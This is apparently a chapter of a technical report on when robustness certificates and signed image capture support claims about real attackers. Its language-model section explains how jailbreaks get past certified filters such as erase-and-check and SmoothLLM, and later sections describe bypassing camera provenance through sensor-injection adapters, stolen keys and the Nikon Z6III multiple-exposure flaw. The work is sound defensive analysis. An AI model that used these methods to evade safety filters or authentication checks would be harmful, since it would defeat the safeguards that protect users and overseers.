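The evidence for G6 also has to allow for an attacker. The GSN standard gives a hypothetical example of an insulin pump that may no longer match its design documents because a patient has altered it. In the example, this risk is considered acceptable because no tampering has been reported and the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. A lack of reports is weaker evidence when someone may be trying to hide a change, so the shop is right to compare the files directly.

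The developers could try to refute D1 with a second defeater, D2, which might state that staff inspect every item and remove fakes before the camera records them. D2 would need its own evidence, such as trials in which staff examine fakes made to deceive both them and the classifier. If the evidence supported D2, D1 would no longer count against the case, but G4 would still need evidence that customers can't choose genuine items that the classifier mislabels.

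They could instead turn G4 into an assumption and attach it to S1. The diagram would then be complete, but it would support only the claim that the 30% limit holds if no customer selects or builds an item to fool the sorter. Writing this condition into G1 would be clearer, because a manager who reads only the top line would see it there. Accepting D1 as a small remaining risk would be harder to defend, since the refunds give customers a motive.

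A third approach is to replace G4 with two narrower goals. The first would state that customers built or selected at most 1% of returned items to fool the sorter. The second would state that a check accepts at most 5% of those items, even when the customers know how the check works. The remaining items would still have to satisfy the original premises. With evidence for both goals, the developers could claim that items meant to fool the sorter cause errors on at most 0.05% of all returns. The overall limit in G1 would stay at 30%, because the share of such items could be zero, where the bound is highest. The developers should also add to G1 that an individual attempt at fraud may succeed up to 5% of the time.

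## Which deployments can support the premise

The shop example lacked evidence about the items in front of the camera. No test of the classifier could supply that kind of evidence, so it has to come from the deployment. The relevant questions are who creates the input, who can alter it, what limits the alteration, and what would show that the limit is real. The deployments below start with one where an attacker controls almost nothing and end with one where the attacker writes the whole input.

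### A closed inspection line

Suppose a factory photographs every part its own machines make, and a classifier checks the pictures for cracks. A fixed camera takes the pictures under fixed lamps, and a cable carries them to a computer in a locked cabinet. An outsider can't choose which parts are photographed or alter the pictures. The factory can support this with evidence that security inspectors ordinarily ask for, such as entry records, seals on the camera and cabinet, and tests for outside network connections. Staff can also photograph a reference part on every shift to detect changes in the lamps or lens.

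The provenance premise is about as defensible in the factory as it can be, but the certificate adds little. If nobody can change a picture, ε is zero, and the bound on errors is the ordinary error rate. Training a network for certification usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, so the factory might do better with an uncertified one. Against deliberate attacks, a certificate is worth using only where an attacker can make a small change but not a large one.

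The same equipment supports the premise much less well if it inspects parts from a supplier. A supplier who gets paid for every accepted part is like the shop's dishonest customer, and could fill cracks or learn which cracked parts the classifier passes.

### Interference of limited power

Physics sometimes allows an attacker a small change but not a large one. For example, a receiver might record 1,024 samples of a radio signal, from which a classifier identifies the type of transmitter. Scale the samples so that the honest signal has an average power of 1. Power is the average of the squared samples, so the honest signal has an ℓ2 norm of √1,024 = 32. An attacker outside the fence transmits at the same time, and the two signals add together at the receiver. If the attacker's signal arrives with at most 1% of the honest signal's power, its norm is at most

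√(1,024 × 0.01) = 3.2.

An ℓ2 certificate of radius 3.2 would cover any waveform this attacker can add. Unlike the usual limits on pixel changes, the limit on these additions follows from the attacker's situation, and it is in the same norm as the certificate.

The evidence would be measurements of received power and an argument about what equipment an attacker could bring. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance. An attacker who halves the distance delivers four times the power, which doubles the norm to 6.4. A stronger amplifier or a directional antenna has a similar effect.

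The attacker must also be unable to transmit alone. When the honest transmitter is silent, the attacker's signal is the whole input, and a receiver that automatically amplifies weak signals will raise it to normal strength. The attacker has then made an input from scratch, despite the power limit. To prevent this, the receiver could ignore any signal below a fixed power that the attacker can't reach.

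A different limit applies if a plant has 20 pressure gauges and an intruder can reach only two of them. The intruder can change those two readings by any amount, so a certificate with a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius wouldn't cover the attack, but one that limits the number of changed readings would. Separate cables and locks would be evidence for this limit. But if all 20 readings pass through one computer, an intruder who takes it over can change all of them.

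In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need changes that no person could detect, and they found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers by giving them deniability or delaying discovery, but if a subtle edit doesn't work, they can make a more obvious one or start from a different input. The radio and gauge examples don't contradict this finding, because their limits come from what the attacker can reach, not what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues also mention an earlier study of spam filters that limited the number of changes and gave a realistic reason for doing so. Bounded edits can therefore be a realistic threat, but the size and norm of the bound have to come from the deployment.

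### Hospital imaging

A hospital scans a patient whom an attacker normally didn't choose and stores the image in an archive. Some employees can access the archive even if outsiders can't. Permission to write to a file rarely limits how much of it a person may change, so an employee who can brighten one pixel can also draw in a tumour or substitute another patient's scan.

The substitute scan is genuine and may have a large certified radius. But premise 2 fails because the employee chose the scan, and even a correct answer about it would be about the wrong patient.

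A radiologist who also looks at the scan might deter the employee from drawing in a crude tumour, but a substituted scan would look genuine because it is a real scan. The radiologist's review is therefore weak support for assuming that edits are small. The support is stronger if the radiologist compares each scan with the patient's earlier ones. The hospital could then run a trial to measure how many edited and substituted scans radiologists catch, but this would give a detection rate, not a value for ε.

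Checking the file itself is simpler. The scanner can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and the hospital can store it out of employees' reach with the patient's identity and the examination number. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered or swapped the file since the scanner computed the hash. ε is then zero, as on the factory line, and the relevant measure is ordinary accuracy. The scanner can also sign the file, though what the signature proves is a separate question. Neither method helps if the clinic operating the scanner profits from a particular diagnosis.

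### Road scenes

Anyone can change what a car's camera sees, however good the camera's link to the car's computer is. Research on small edits often uses the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, with no attacker involved.

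No norm describes all the ways people can change a street scene. Shops sell T-shirts printed with speed-limit signs, and a pedestrian wearing one adds a sign to the scene without meaning any harm. A self-driving car has to handle missing and misleading signs anyway, so Gilmer and colleagues doubt that resistance to tiny edits is worth worse performance on ordinary signs.

They apply the same reasoning to two other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could design a number plate that a computer misreads, but a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, or some simulated mud, defeats the reviewer as well. A cheque that makes a bank's machine read too large an amount will fail when a teller looks at it, so ordinary forgery may be the better option. In both cases the easier attack makes a large change to the input, which a certificate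 doesn't cover.

### A stolen phone and a guarded door

A thief trying to unlock a phone that uses face recognition can hold anything up to it, in private and without having to look natural. The thief doesn't have to start from a random picture of the owner's face. Gilmer and colleagues classify this as an attack without input constraints, except that the thief must physically make the object. They cite a report of a successful attack on the iPhone X, which measured depth as well as brightness.

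The phone can still limit the number of attempts. If each mask has a 1% chance of working and the phone demands a passcode after five failures, the thief's chance is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. To support a figure like 1%, the manufacturer would have to test the phone with good masks made by people who know how it works, because a certified radius around photographs of the owner doesn't provide that figure.

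At a building entrance, the earlier rule that a disguise must pass for a real face applies only if guards check visitors' faces. A banned group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. If the visitor has to impersonate a particular authorised person, a prosthetic mask that fools both the guards and the camera is more useful than patterned glasses that fool only the camera. The guards make the attack harder, but they don't keep the input within ε of any particular image.

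### Uploads, spam and malware

People who upload files usually made them or can remake them. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam, an advertisement sent as a picture. The sender composed the whole picture to avoid statistical filters, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Other uploaders do have an original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the match watchable while getting past a program that recognises copyrighted video. But the viewers also want the stream to get through, and will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, all of which change most of the pixel values. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person must likewise keep that person recognisable, but doesn't need to hide the edits.

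Gilmer and colleagues imitated this attacker on the MNIST network that had withstood so many small edits. They let the attack freely change any pixel more than two steps from the digit's ink. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

Malware authors have even more freedom, because their programs only have to run and do damage. Some defence papers assume that the author starts from a random existing malicious program and changes a few of the features the detector measures. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, since sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. They add that an imperfect detector can still be worthwhile if the features it uses are hard to change, or if it only sorts known types of malware for human analysts.

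A website can't make uploaders start from natural inputs, but it can limit how often they try. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that it might ban an account after one prohibited upload. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach in Facebook's spam system, which has several layers of checks. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that send many trial inputs, and few events therefore reach the deep learning in the final layer. These measures help limit the number of attempts in the mixed-stream claim from the previous section, but they are not evidence for the provenance premise.

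### Prompts to language models

A language model's input is a prompt, the text it responds to. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some jailbreaks consist of a plainly harmful request followed by a nonsense string found by computer search. Most certified defences address this type.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The defence erases the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It applies the filter to the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

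The proof considers a received prompt P + α, where P is a harmful request and α is an added ending of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly P, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check must reject P + α, whatever α contains. Other versions of the defence handle a block inserted anywhere in the prompt, or single tokens scattered through it. The scattered case takes a lot of computation, since a 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens missing.

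The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests that nobody has altered. Kumar and colleagues report 92% on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a smaller classifier trained for the purpose. Neither figure depends on d. A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters too. That was 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller classifier when the defence erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

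The premise is that the attacker starts from a harmful request that the filter would recognise and adds at most d tokens. A user who writes the whole prompt can instead word the request so that the filter doesn't recognise it. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the test requests without any rewording. Even the perfect score on 120 requests is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of about 2.5% on requests of the same kind, and it doesn't bound the miss rate on requests written to get past the filter.

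SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), its certificate treats the prompt as a goal followed by an attack string and assumes that the attack fails if at least k characters of that string change. A certificate for an image classifier needs no such assumption about how the attack behaves. Voting also amplifies differences in how often a random change spoils the attack. With ten copies, if a change spoils the attack 80% of the time, there is a 99.4% chance that at least half of the copies are harmless. If it spoils the attack only 20% of the time, the chance is 3.3%.

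*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that the assumption about k characters rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure based on measurements of two known attacks. This is more realistic but still depends on future attacks being about as fragile as those two.

When the harmful meaning runs throughout an ordinary-looking text, there is no separate attack string to erase or scramble. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such jailbreaks on six models and found an average success rate of 13.3% with no defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

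*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that the application fixes part of the prompt and the attacker changes at most R tokens in the rest. Their defence shows the model many copies of the prompt, each with only k of the N changeable tokens visible, and takes a majority vote. Let q be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens.

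The paper certifies a result against R changes if the winning share of the vote exceeds the other by more than 1 − 2q. This condition is too weak. Suppose a prompt has three changeable tokens, each copy shows one of them, and the model refuses every time. For two changes, q is 1/3, and the winning margin of 1 exceeds 1 − 2/3, so the condition certifies the refusal. But if an attacker replaces two of the tokens with ones that make the model comply, it complies on two copies in three and the vote flips.

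A margin above 2 − 2q would be sufficient, because the changes can affect at most a share 1 − q of the copies. Even a unanimous vote would then be enough only if q is above one half. To certify ten changes among 100 tokens, each copy could show at most six tokens, which is very little for a model to judge by. The paper also reports that its defence cut the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This experimental result doesn't depend on the formula.

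*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a guarantee that does not require a starting prompt. The method uses a language model as a filter and searches for instructions that keep its rate of missed attacks below a chosen level. The guarantee comes from testing the filter on a sample of attacks. For one fixed set of instructions, 59 attacks without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Comparing several sets of instructions requires a larger sample. The guarantee does not limit the length or wording of an attack, but its proof assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as later ones. An attacker who studies the finished filter and writes a new prompt to get past it breaks that assumption.

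A bounded insertion is more plausible when the attacker is not the user. Suppose an assistant summarises product reviews, and the website limits each review to 50 tokens. An attacker who writes one review controls a known part of the prompt, and the website's software can enforce the limit. But this attacker wants to turn a harmless request into a harmful action, and erase-and-check only guarantees that a harmful request won't pass as safe. This deployment would need a certificate that the inserted text can't cause a harmful action.

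### What attackers are known to do

There is little evidence about real attackers, but what exists gives no reason to expect them to make small edits to natural inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients, the calculations that researchers use to find harmful edits. They answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. The search is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since a victim who sees only the final input may not know how the attacker found it.

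Another dataset comes from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, websites that imitate a trusted one to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training set, so they weren't slightly edited copies of pages it had been trained on. In a small subset of the others, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. The sample leaves out any phishing page that the detector confidently accepted, so it isn't evidence of how the most successful attackers work.

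A 2021 contest also suggests that people can do well without gradients. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose inner workings they couldn't see, using as few trial submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 submissions and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that watch network traffic for intruders, because outsiders can't see the model or send it test queries, and that simple changes made without that access are more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace gradients with random trials and keep the best result. A lack of gradients therefore slows some attacks but doesn't confine attackers to inputs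 near natural ones.

Surveys of companies are another possible source, but they mostly measure awareness and defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their systems, detect attacks or respond to them. Companies without the tools to detect attacks can't give reliable figures for how often they occur. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found nothing that predicted which organisations would face threats, though the number of defences depended on whether an organisation had met threats or expected to become a target. A developer who wants to assume that attackers are rare would need records from the system in question.

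The table gives the premise that each deployment would need before a certificate could support a claim about attackers.

| Deployment | Premise needed | Is it defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspecting its own parts | Outsiders can't choose parts, or change pictures by more than ε | Yes, but if they can't change pictures at all, the certificate adds little |
| Factory inspecting a supplier's parts | The supplier doesn't select or prepare parts to fool the classifier | Not without a separate check of the parts |
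| Radio receiver behind a fence | An honest signal is always present, and the attacker's received power stays below a measured limit | Plausibly, if the assumptions about distance and equipment hold |
| Gauges on separate lines | The attacker controls at most a known number of gauges | Plausibly, with a certificate that counts changed readings |
| Hospital archive | Insiders change scans by at most ε and never substitute them | No, though a file check can show that nothing has changed |
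| Road camera | Nobody places or alters objects to fool the classifier | No |
| Face recognition on a stolen phone | The thief presents a randomly chosen natural face with only small changes | No |
| Uploads, spam and malware | The sender starts from a randomly chosen natural file and changes it by at most ε | No |
| Prompt written entirely by the user | The user starts from a harmful request that the filter recognises and adds at most d tokens | No |
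| Prompt containing a short text from a third party | An honest user writes the request, and software limits the added text | Plausibly, with a certificate that protects harmless requests |

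## What signed capture proves about an input

Some cameras and scanners support signed capture, which means they sign the data they record so that a recipient can check which device produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature provides evidence about an input's history that the pixels alone can't provide, and it can be strong evidence that nobody altered a picture. That seems to help support the provenance premise, though an attacker could still have chosen or built the scene that the device recorded.

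### How a device signs a picture

Signed capture relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The device makes signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones. The manufacturer signs a statement that the public key belongs to one of its devices. Engineers call this statement a certificate, but "key certificate" is clearer here because the statement is unrelated to robustness certificates.

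When the user takes a picture, the device computes a hash of the pixel data and of details such as the time and exposure. It signs the hash with its private key, then stores the signature and the key certificate with the picture.

The recipient's software recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. If anyone has changed the signed data, even by one bit, the check fails. The software then checks the manufacturer's signature on the key certificate. The manufacturer's key may have a key certificate from another organisation, so the software follows the chain until it reaches a key it already trusts. It should also check whether the manufacturer has revoked any key certificate in the chain, for example because a key has leaked.

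Several camera makers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for adding signed records of a picture's origin and later edits. Canon announced a C2PA system for news organisations, to be introduced from May 2026. Canon warns that the recorded capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may not be exact. The signature shows that nobody has changed the recorded time since it was signed, but not that the clock was right.

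### From the signature to the scene

Going from a valid signature to the conclusion that an input is natural takes several steps, and each conclusion in the table depends on the one above it.

| Conclusion | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone signed exactly these data with the device's private key | The signature method is secure |
| The device itself signed them | Nobody has copied the private key |
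| The device's sensor recorded them | Nobody can feed other data into the signing process |
| They are a natural input | No attacker arranged or selected the scene |

The provenance premise depends on the last conclusion, but the cryptography directly supports only the first. In the shop that sorts returned goods, a signing camera would support the claim about the camera link but not the one about the items.

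Ryan (2026) proposes a photo authentication system for journalism in *The Birthmark Standard* and acknowledges this limit: "Staged photographs pass validation." An attacker can also display a generated picture on a screen and photograph it. The signature is valid because the sensor did record the screen. Re-photographing changes the colours, sharpness and angle, which may spoil an attack that depends on exact pixel values. But the attacker can adjust the picture, photograph it again and submit only a version that the classifier mislabels. The signature doesn't show how many other versions the attacker discarded.

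### Attacks in front of the camera and behind it

Remote identity checks face the same problem. Suppose a bank asks new customers to film their faces with a phone. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video into the system behind it.

A signature made in the sensor can expose injected video, because the attacker has no valid signature for it, but it doesn't expose a mask, because the sensor records the mask faithfully and validly signs the footage. To detect a mask, the bank needs evidence about the scene, such as depth measurements or the person's response to an unpredictable request. A system that passes tests with masks and screens may still accept injected video, so the bank needs separate test results for each attack.

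An injection attack may not require breaking into the phone's software. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that the connection between the image sensor and the processor normally neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixel data. Shops sell adapters that convert a computer's video output into the format the processor expects. With one, an attacker can connect a computer in place of the sensor and play a generated video, which the phone's signing software will sign as if the camera had recorded it. This gives the attacker much more precise control over the pixels than photographing a screen does.

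Jang proposes having the sensor and the processor authenticate each other. The sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each frame, and the processor rejects any frame whose code is wrong or whose number is out of sequence. The MIPI Alliance, an industry standards group, has published a similar framework, mainly for driver assistance in cars. That framework protects the data only as far as the processor. This may be enough for a car, which uses the pictures itself, but an outside recipient also needs a signature on the finished file.

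### Outside material, stolen keys and revocation

A device may also have ordinary functions that bring outside material into a signed picture. For example, a camera might blend a new exposure with a picture from its memory card and sign the result as a new photograph. The attacker then needs neither special hardware nor the private key.

An attacker with a copy of the private key can sign any file on a computer, without the camera. Jang reports that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware (the built-in software) of Canon and Nikon cameras, which compromised those companies' image authentication systems. Newer designs keep the key in protected hardware. Ryan's design relies on the unmeasured assumption that extracting secrets from such hardware would cost over $100,000 per camera. If every camera has its own key, the manufacturer can revoke a stolen key without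 affecting other owners.

Signatures on files already in circulation still match after revocation, so those files fail only if the recipient's software checks for it. A manufacturer that wants to keep accepting pictures taken before a key was stolen needs a trustworthy signing time. If the time comes only from the device, a thief with the key can backdate new pictures.

A missing signature is weak evidence of an attack, because social media platforms often strip signed metadata when they compress or convert pictures. A website that rejected every unsigned picture would therefore turn away many honest users. But if it accepted unsigned pictures on the same terms as signed ones, checking signatures would give it little protection, because attackers would send their pictures unsigned.

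### The Nikon Z6III

In 2025, a flaw in one camera model exposed two of these weaknesses. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) released firmware version 2.00 for its Z6III camera, along with its first C2PA signing service. Owners could request a key certificate through the Nikon Imaging Cloud website and load it onto the camera. Nikon said this would let them prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera, but noted in a footnote that pictures edited inside the camera would not carry provenance information.

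Adam Horshack, a photographer, found a way around this within about a week. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes, he used two Z6III cameras, only one of which had signing enabled. With the other, he photographed a graphic he had made in Photoshop. He moved the memory card to the signing camera and selected its multiple-exposure mode, which can overlay a new exposure on a stored raw file. He took the new exposure with the lens cap on, so it added nothing visible. The camera signed the combined picture, and the public verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes C2PA, accepted it.

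Horshack hadn't broken the cryptography. The key was genuine and the signature matched the file, but the signing camera's sensor had recorded only darkness.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He wrote a program to convert ordinary image files into Nikon's raw format, inserted the picture into a raw file from his second camera, and used the multiple-exposure mode again. No camera had photographed the picture, even from a screen. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, he planned to release the program as open-source software, partly because it had harmless uses such as adding composition grids.

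Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every key certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Honest photographers also lost their proof of origin, and Nikon told them they could no longer use the credentials on pictures signed with those certificates.

Even this did not stop false pictures from passing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported two remaining problems. A camera lost its key certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's website, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. The available verification tools also didn't check for revocation by default, so they still accepted the pictures. When Horshack forced the check, his false pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source C2PA program, to make the check automatic, since Nikon couldn't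 change other organisations' software.

Nikon said it would announce the service's return on the Imaging Cloud website. When it revoked the certificates, it had given no timetable for a fix, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The camera has since received firmware version 2.01. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists changes to remote shooting, autofocus and exposure but none to image signing, though such a list is weak evidence either way about whether the service has resumed. There seemed to be no press report by early October 2026 that it had.

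For a classifier that relied on these signatures, the flaw would have allowed an attacker to submit generated pictures as genuine photographs.

### Signing inside the sensor

Signing the data first in the sensor prevents outside material from entering before the signature. Apple (2026) uses this approach in Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the feature was not available in China at launch, and users in the European Union could not capture reference images with the phones.

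Each sensor generates its own key pair during manufacture, and Apple certifies the public key. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* adds that Apple records which phone each sensor belongs to, to stop someone from moving a genuine sensor into other equipment. In reference mode, the sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its firmware cannot modify the data. The phone's operating system receives the data already signed, so even if compromised, it can't substitute a different picture without invalidating the signature.

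Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the two signatures on each picture as

σₛ = Sign(R ‖ h) and σₑ = Sign(H(σₛ) ‖ M).

Here R is the raw pixel data, h is a hash of the timestamp and device records, and ‖ joins items in sequence in the signed data. The sensor produces the signature σₛ. The Secure Enclave, the phone's security processor, uses its own key to produce a second signature, σₑ, which covers a hash of the sensor's signature, H(σₛ), and metadata M from outside the sensor, such as the limits of a digital zoom. Because σₑ covers both, attaching one picture's metadata to another makes σₑ invalid.

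Apple dates a picture using signed time tokens rather than the phone's clock. The phone requests a token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the picture's record, so the picture must be newer than that token. After capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible time. If the phone is offline, the interval between the two tokens can be much longer. The tokens bound when the sensor recorded the light, so a new photograph of an old picture on a screen would carry the time of the new photograph.

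Raw sensor data need processing before people can view them as an ordinary picture. If the user wants a finished picture, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check the signatures, fill in the missing colour values, adjust the tones and compress the picture. Apple then signs the result. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's statement that it can revoke single photos or all photos from one sensor. As with Nikon, revoking a finished picture helps only if the recipient's software checks for revocation.

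A recipient also has to trust the processing. The servers prove which software they are running, and Apple says experts can examine that software to confirm it doesn't alter the picture's content. Husain and Nguyen argue that this kind of proof identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. In their small imitation of the system, two programs passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of each photograph almost exactly. Their concern was privacy, and they don't claim that Apple keeps such data. But their reasoning also applies to authenticity, because confidence that the software renders pictures faithfully has to come from examining it.

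Apple promises that each reference image is a genuine photograph that an iPhone's own sensor recorded within a known period. This is the third conclusion in the table, and a photograph of a screen satisfies it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after the launch and also questioned whether identity verification was a suitable use.

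Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, reports that Apple also uses a private AI model to score whether the raw data have the physical characteristics expected of an Apple sensor. He adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this analysis looks for re-photographed screens. Even if it does, the result is a probability from a model that attackers can try to fool, so it lacks the certainty of the signature check.

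All finished reference images carry the same Apple signature, and the design is meant to prevent outsiders from telling whether two pictures came from the same phone. This protects photographers in dangerous places, but it also means a website can't use the signature to limit attempts per phone and would have to limit them per user account instead.

### What is left for a robustness certificate

A system that accepts only files with valid signatures excludes both substituted files and small digital edits. If the signature covers the exact file that reaches the classifier, ε is zero after signing, as on the closed factory line, so a robustness certificate adds no protection against digital edits.

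The defender could relax the rule and accept files that differ slightly from a signed original. A robustness certificate could then protect against those edits. But the system normally needs the original to check that the difference is small, and if it has the original, it can classify that instead.

The certificate might still help with disturbances that occur before the sensor signs the data, such as a sticker on an object or a lamp aimed at the scene. These affect the picture even when every signature is valid. But ε may not be a useful measure of them. The table gives the size of some plausible changes to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total, scaled from 0 to 1.

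| Disturbance | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Extra light raises every value by 8 brightness steps | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| A sticker over 1% of the picture changes each value there by half the full range | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| Two shots of an unchanged scene, each with random sensor noise of one step | Varies | About 2.2 |

An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 would cover the extra light, but not the sticker. None of the three changes fits within an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, the largest in the earlier table of results for randomized smoothing. In the last row, nobody has disturbed anything. (The noise figure is an assumption about the picture that reaches the classifier, since shrinking a photograph usually reduces noise.)

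A small physical change can therefore be large in pixel distance. An attacker who can reach the scene can usually make a bigger change anyway, as with the stop sign. A certificate for disturbances before capture would need a physical limit on the attacker, such as the power limit on the radio transmitter outside the fence. A signature made after the light arrives can't enforce that limit.

### Where a signature and a certificate help together

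Signed capture and robustness certificates can work together when the classifier can only get a slightly altered copy of a trusted original. Suppose a remote camera has too little bandwidth to send full pictures and too little computing power to run the classifier. A protected unit beside the camera checks the signature on each original, compresses the picture and signs the smaller file. Some compression methods guarantee that no pixel value will change by more than a chosen amount, such as two brightness steps.

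Let x be the original and x̃ the picture the classifier receives after decompression. The unit's signature shows that x̃ came from x, and the compression method guarantees that they differ by at most 2/255 in ℓ∞. If x̃ has a certified radius of at least 2/255, then f(x̃) = f(x), so the compression did not change the answer. Here the provenance premise's limit on changes has a definite value, ε = 2/255, and evidence to support it. The signature and certificate don't show that f(x) is correct or that no attacker chose the scene.

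Ordinary compression often changes a picture too much for this to work with an ℓ2 certificate. Rounding each of the 150,528 values to the nearest of 256 levels moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.76, which current methods can certify. But a typical error of three brightness steps per value, which people would probably hardly notice, moves it by about 4.6. Staying within a radius of 2.0 would require a typical error of at most about 1.3 steps.

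If no attacker can influence the compression, it is simpler for the developers to measure an uncertified classifier's accuracy on compressed pictures. A certificate is more useful when they need assurance about each answer, or when an attacker can interfere with the channel, but only weakly.

Suppose a camera keeps signed originals and also sends copies over an analogue video link, where a distant attacker can add a little interference. The receiver can't check the signature against a noisy copy, because any change breaks the match. It has to rely on a physical limit to the interference, ε, and a certificate can cover changes up to that limit. The signed originals still help, because engineers can later take a random sample of them and measure how much the received copies differ. If all 300 copies in a sample are within ε, the engineers can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of copies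 exceeded it during that period. They would still need a reason to believe that attackers couldn't move closer or use a stronger transmitter afterwards.

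## Detecting inputs that do not belong

Most inputs arrive without a signature, so a system often has to check their content. The simplest check uses the classifier's confidence. A neural network computes a score for each label and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. The system could reject any input whose highest confidence is low, but this works only if the network gives low confidence to inputs unlike its training data.

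### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that standard networks can behave in the opposite way. Their theorem covers networks built from linear steps and ReLUs, which include most image classifiers. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. If fₖ is the score for label k, then for some label k

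exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞.

The left side is the network's confidence in label k, so the confidence eventually exceeds any level below 100%.

The proof uses the points αx on the ray from the origin through x, where α grows without limit. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually stay in a single region. Each score then has the form αvₖ + aₖ, so the label with the largest slope vₖ eventually has the highest score, by a margin that grows with α. For example, if three labels have scores of 2α, α and 0, the top confidence is 67% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

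The theorem requires that no two labels have identical score formulas, apart from the constant, in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number. This doesn't help, because the attacker can go further along the ray.

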